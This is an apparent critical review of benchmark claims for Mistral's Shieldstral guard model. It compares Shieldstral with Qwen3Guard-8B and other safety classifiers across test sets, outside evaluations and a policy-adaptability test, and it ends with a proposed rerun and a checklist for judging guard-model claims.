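| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 82.8 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 85.6 | 98.5 | 86.1 |
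| Qwen3Guard-8B, better mode for each set | 82.8 | 81.3 | 86.1 | 88.9 | 100.0 | 87.8 |

Shieldstral's 3.4-point lead over Qwen3Guard falls to 1.7 points if Qwen3Guard runs in loose mode throughout, and to zero if it runs in the better mode for each set. Which comparison is fair depends on how Mistral prompted its own model.

Shieldstral takes an instruction, a yes/no question and the text to judge. The instruction can set how strict the model should be. For training, Mistral wrote a separate pool of instructions for each dataset and matched their strictness to the dataset's labels. For example, it paired jailbreak data with strict instructions and data about the quality of responses with lenient ones. The model therefore learned to move its boundary between safe and unsafe when the instruction changes.

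If Mistral matched the instruction to each test set, Shieldstral had the same advantage that Qwen3Guard gets when it is scored in its better mode for each set, and the two models tie. If Mistral used one instruction for all the test sets, Shieldstral's 1.7-point lead over Qwen3Guard's loose mode better reflects the difference between the models.

The technical report doesn't settle this. Its appendices list the categories for the adaptability test and the prompts used to generate data, but not the instructions for the public benchmarks. The only hint is in the description of the input format, where Mistral says it expects the instruction to be "constant across a dataset or task", which would allow a different instruction for each test set. Mistral could answer the question by publishing the benchmark instructions, which are only a few lines of text.

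On English responses, Shieldstral and Qwen3Guard-8B are tied even when Qwen3Guard-8B's score is averaged across its modes. On RTP-LX prompts, Shieldstral scores 70.3, which is above Qwen3Guard-8B's average of 67.3 but far below the 84.8 that the YuFeng-XGuard team measured for Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode.

### Did Shieldstral train on the benchmarks' training splits?

Mistral probably trained Shieldstral on the training splits of the same datasets it used for testing, though it doesn't confirm this or name its training datasets. Mistral held out the test samples, but that doesn't rule out training on the training splits.

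Several clues suggest that much of the public training data may have come from the same sources as the tests. Mistral derived its training categories from those of 11 open-source datasets, and one category, "Guns and Illegal Weapons", has almost the same name as a category in Aegis. Mistral also used the Aegis 2.0 validation split to compare versions of the model before choosing the final mix. In its technical report, Mistral describes the version trained only on public data as "well-calibrated to standard benchmarks", as one would expect if the sources overlapped.

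Shieldstral's largest lead over GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B is also on Aegis 2.0 responses, at 87.2 to 75.2. Training on Aegis data could explain part of that lead.

### The adaptability test

Mistral built this test to measure whether a model can apply a rule it hasn't seen before. It has 52 narrow categories of harm, grouped into 26 broader ones and 12 broader still, with one fixed question for each of the 90. A language model rewrote harmless texts in two ways, once to break the rule in the question and once to break a neighbouring rule. In Mistral's example, the question is whether a text describes deliberate physical harm. The right answer is "yes" for the first version, which describes an assault, and "no" for the second, which describes a kidnapping.

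Both versions are unsafe, but a guard model with a fixed policy that correctly flags both is marked wrong on one of them. Mistral's test is a sensible way to compare policy-adaptive models, but it provides little evidence about whether Shieldstral is better than Qwen3Guard at finding harm.

The table has F1 scores for six of the 12 broadest categories.

| Category | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard-8B | ShieldGemma-9B | Nemotron-3.5 4B | GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | Shieldstral |
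|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 59.0 | 62.6 | 87.4 | 94.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 |
| Sexual abuse | 6.9 | 66.2 | 72.9 | 93.5 | 91.0 | 85.7 |
| Hate and harassment | 4.0 | 67.5 | 86.0 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 93.4 |
| Property crime | 0.0 | 70.8 | 93.8 | 90.3 | 95.6 | 93.8 |
| Privacy violations | 18.2 | 69.8 | 96.7 | 93.2 | 96.4 | 93.3 |
| Health harm | 1.0 | 71.9 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 85.1 |

A program that answered "yes" to every question would score 66.7 if "yes" were the right answer half the time, and 77 if it were right about 62% of the time. The share in Mistral's validation set was about 62%, which follows from the accuracy of an untrained model that always answered "no". Qwen3Guard's scores are mostly close to 66.7, as one would expect from a model that flags nearly everything as unsafe.

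PolyGuard's scores must have another cause. It flagged 92.9% of the unsafe prompts in BELLS-O, so it is very unlikely to have labelled every text about property crime as safe. Mistral probably didn't score it on its safe/unsafe label. PolyGuard also names the type of harm, and Mistral may have counted a "yes" only when that type matched the one in the question, but the technical report doesn't explain the scoring rule.

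The same gap affects Qwen3Guard, which assigns one of nine harm categories. Mistral could use these to answer some of the questions, such as whether a text contains sexual content or personal data, but not to separate theft from vandalism or assault from kidnapping. If Mistral used only the safety label, it ignored relevant output. If it used the categories, readers need to know how it matched nine categories to 90 questions.

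Among the models that accept a policy, Shieldstral does well but doesn't stand out. ShieldGemma-9B, from 2024, matches or beats it in three of the six categories, and Nemotron-3.5 beats it in four. Nemotron-3.5 has only about a billion more parameters than Shieldstral, although it reasoned before answering in this test. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B's lead might have been larger with better policy text. It scored 65.0 on attacks on groups and 68.2 on attacks on individuals, while Shieldstral scored above 92 on both. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B apparently couldn't distinguish the two categories using the descriptions it was given.

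### Tests by other companies

Two detailed outside tests of Shieldstral have appeared since its release, both from companies with their own guard models. These companies have an interest in beating Shieldstral but no obvious reason to favour Qwen3Guard over it, so their results for those two models are more useful than the results for their own.

HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers ran 35 guard models on 19 groups of tests, 16 of them public. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Shieldstral ranks fourth and Qwen3Guard-8B sixth. On the public groups alone, Shieldstral scores 0.728 overall and Qwen3Guard-8B scores 0.699 (the second figure is this report's own calculation).

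Nearly all of that lead comes from one group, RTP-LX. The overall score is a geometric mean, so a very low score in one group has a large effect. Both models flagged so many harmless texts in RTP-LX that Shieldstral scored only 0.192 and Qwen3Guard 0.108. Without that group, their overall scores are nearly equal, at 0.796 and 0.792. The developers apparently ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, because they report an OpenAI Moderation score of 66.1 for its smallest version, which is close to Qwen's strict-mode score (66.5) and far from its loose-mode score (77.6).

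The same run supports Mistral's claims about speed. Shieldstral took a median of 14.7 milliseconds per request and Qwen3Guard-8B took 152.7.

Ovalle and colleagues tested Shieldstral on Reflection's own benchmark of 3,195 requests and 4,338 responses. They gave Shieldstral and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B the policy from Reflection's guard model, Iris Content Guard, while Qwen3Guard used its built-in policy. The last two columns show the share of harmful items each model caught when the researchers set its threshold to flag at most 5% of safe items.

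| Guard model | F1, requests | F1, responses | Safe requests flagged | Requests caught at 5% limit | Responses caught at 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 73.5 | 71.0 | 17.4% | 40.4% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 78.4 | 73.9 | 29.3% | 43.2% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 64.0 | 64.1 | 5.9% | 47.1% | 64.9% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 76.5 | 67.9 | 4.8% | 66.1% | 35.4% |

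If Qwen3Guard's modes are averaged, as Mistral does, Shieldstral would beat it by about two points on both requests and responses. Against strict mode alone, Shieldstral loses by five points on requests and three on responses. At the 5% limit, which removes most of the mode's effect, Qwen3Guard catches three to seven points more of the harmful requests than Shieldstral and about the same share of harmful responses. Shieldstral got no visible benefit from having the benchmark's policy.

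GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B catches far more harmful requests than Shieldstral at the 5% limit but far fewer harmful responses, so "matches" is a poor description of how the two models compare.

### Does Shieldstral follow a new policy?

Reflection's tests on public benchmarks allow a rough check. Ovalle and colleagues had two large general-purpose models compare every label with Reflection's policy and removed the items where both models disagreed with the label. Most of the removed items were ones that a benchmark labels harmful but Reflection's policy allows, so a guard model that followed the policy would let them through.

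The researchers removed 168 responses labelled harmful from Aegis 2.0. From the published F1 scores and item counts, we estimate that Shieldstral had flagged between 78% and 86% of them, and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B at most 18%. Shieldstral was given Reflection's policy but largely followed Aegis's rules, which also fits the suspicion that it was trained on Aegis data.

HarmBench shows more clearly that the new policy changed Shieldstral's behaviour considerably. Of the 100 HarmBench prompts that the researchers removed, Shieldstral flagged 29 and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B flagged three. In Mistral's own test, Shieldstral caught about 236 of all 239 HarmBench prompts.

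The prompt may be partly to blame. Mistral recommends asking one narrow question at a time, or a single broad question with a list of categories. Shieldstral wrote one token per item in Reflection's test, so Ovalle and colleagues must have asked one broad question covering all 14 categories. Mistral supports this kind of prompt, but the model's score of 91.3 on the adaptability test came from a different kind. Fourteen narrow questions might work better, but the model would lose much of its speed advantage, because the text to judge comes after the question in the prompt and has to be processed again for each question.

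The two judges could also be wrong about some items. Like GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, they are reasoning models, and they may interpret a policy as it does.

### What stands and what needs a rerun

On English text, Mistral's evidence supports the claim that Shieldstral is about as accurate as much larger guard models, including Qwen3Guard-8B. There is also outside evidence that it responds quickly. An operator with one small GPU and mostly English traffic has good reason to try it.

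Mistral hasn't established that Shieldstral outperforms Qwen3Guard, because the claim depends on an average that no operator would use and on instructions that Mistral hasn't published. Shieldstral's tie with GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B doesn't extend to multilingual prompts. Mistral also calls the model's score "calibrated", but its technical report doesn't give a calibration error.

A rerun would take little compute time. The 11 English test sets have about 16,000 items. At the speeds reported in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Qwen3Guard-8B would finish them in under an hour and Shieldstral in about four minutes. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B would take longer because of its reasoning.

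The tester would run Shieldstral on every set with one strict, one moderate and one lenient instruction, and record the scores behind its answers. For Qwen3Guard, the tester would record the probabilities of all three labels. Shieldstral and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B would each get both a general policy and each set's own rules. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful behaviour by AI agents, has a good procedure for setting thresholds. It ran each guard model with its official template, chose the model's threshold on training and validation items, and applied that threshold once to the test items.

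The results would include a paired confidence interval for each difference, and recall and the false-positive rate for each set. If Shieldstral still led Qwen3Guard-8B by a point or two with both models tuned this way, Mistral could fairly claim that Shieldstral outperforms a model more than twice its size.

The rerun also needs test items from a source that none of the models trained on. The prompts that BELLS-O's researchers wrote themselves would work for English. Mistral could help by naming its training datasets and searching them for copies of the test items, which nobody else can do.

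For the adaptability test, Mistral could publish its scoring rule and report fixed-policy models separately. It could also add harmless texts, which make up most of an operator's traffic.

### A checklist for guard-model claims

| Question | Answer that should raise doubt |
|---|---|
| Which version and mode of the rival did the tester run? | Just "Qwen3Guard", with no size or mode |
| Who made the test sets? | The vendor made one, and it counts towards the headline average |
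| Do the test sets' rules resemble those of your product? | Nobody knows, because the vendor published only an average |
| Did the vendor search its training data for test items? | "All test data was held out", with no method or overlap figures |
| Did the new model train on the tests' training splits? | The vendor doesn't name its training datasets |
| Did the tester reproduce the rival's published scores? | The rival scores several points lower than in its own report, without explanation |
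| What instructions, policy and reasoning setting did each model get? | The exact text is missing, or reasoning was off for the rival alone |
| Which models could the tester tune, and on what data? | Only the new one, or any model on the test items themselves |
| How many safe items did each model flag? | The vendor reports only F1 or accuracy |
| Does the lead survive if you remove any one test set? | One set supplies most of it |
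| Could the lead be due to chance? | It is under two points and has no confidence interval |
| Can outsiders repeat the test, and has anyone done so? | The vendor released neither the model nor its answers |
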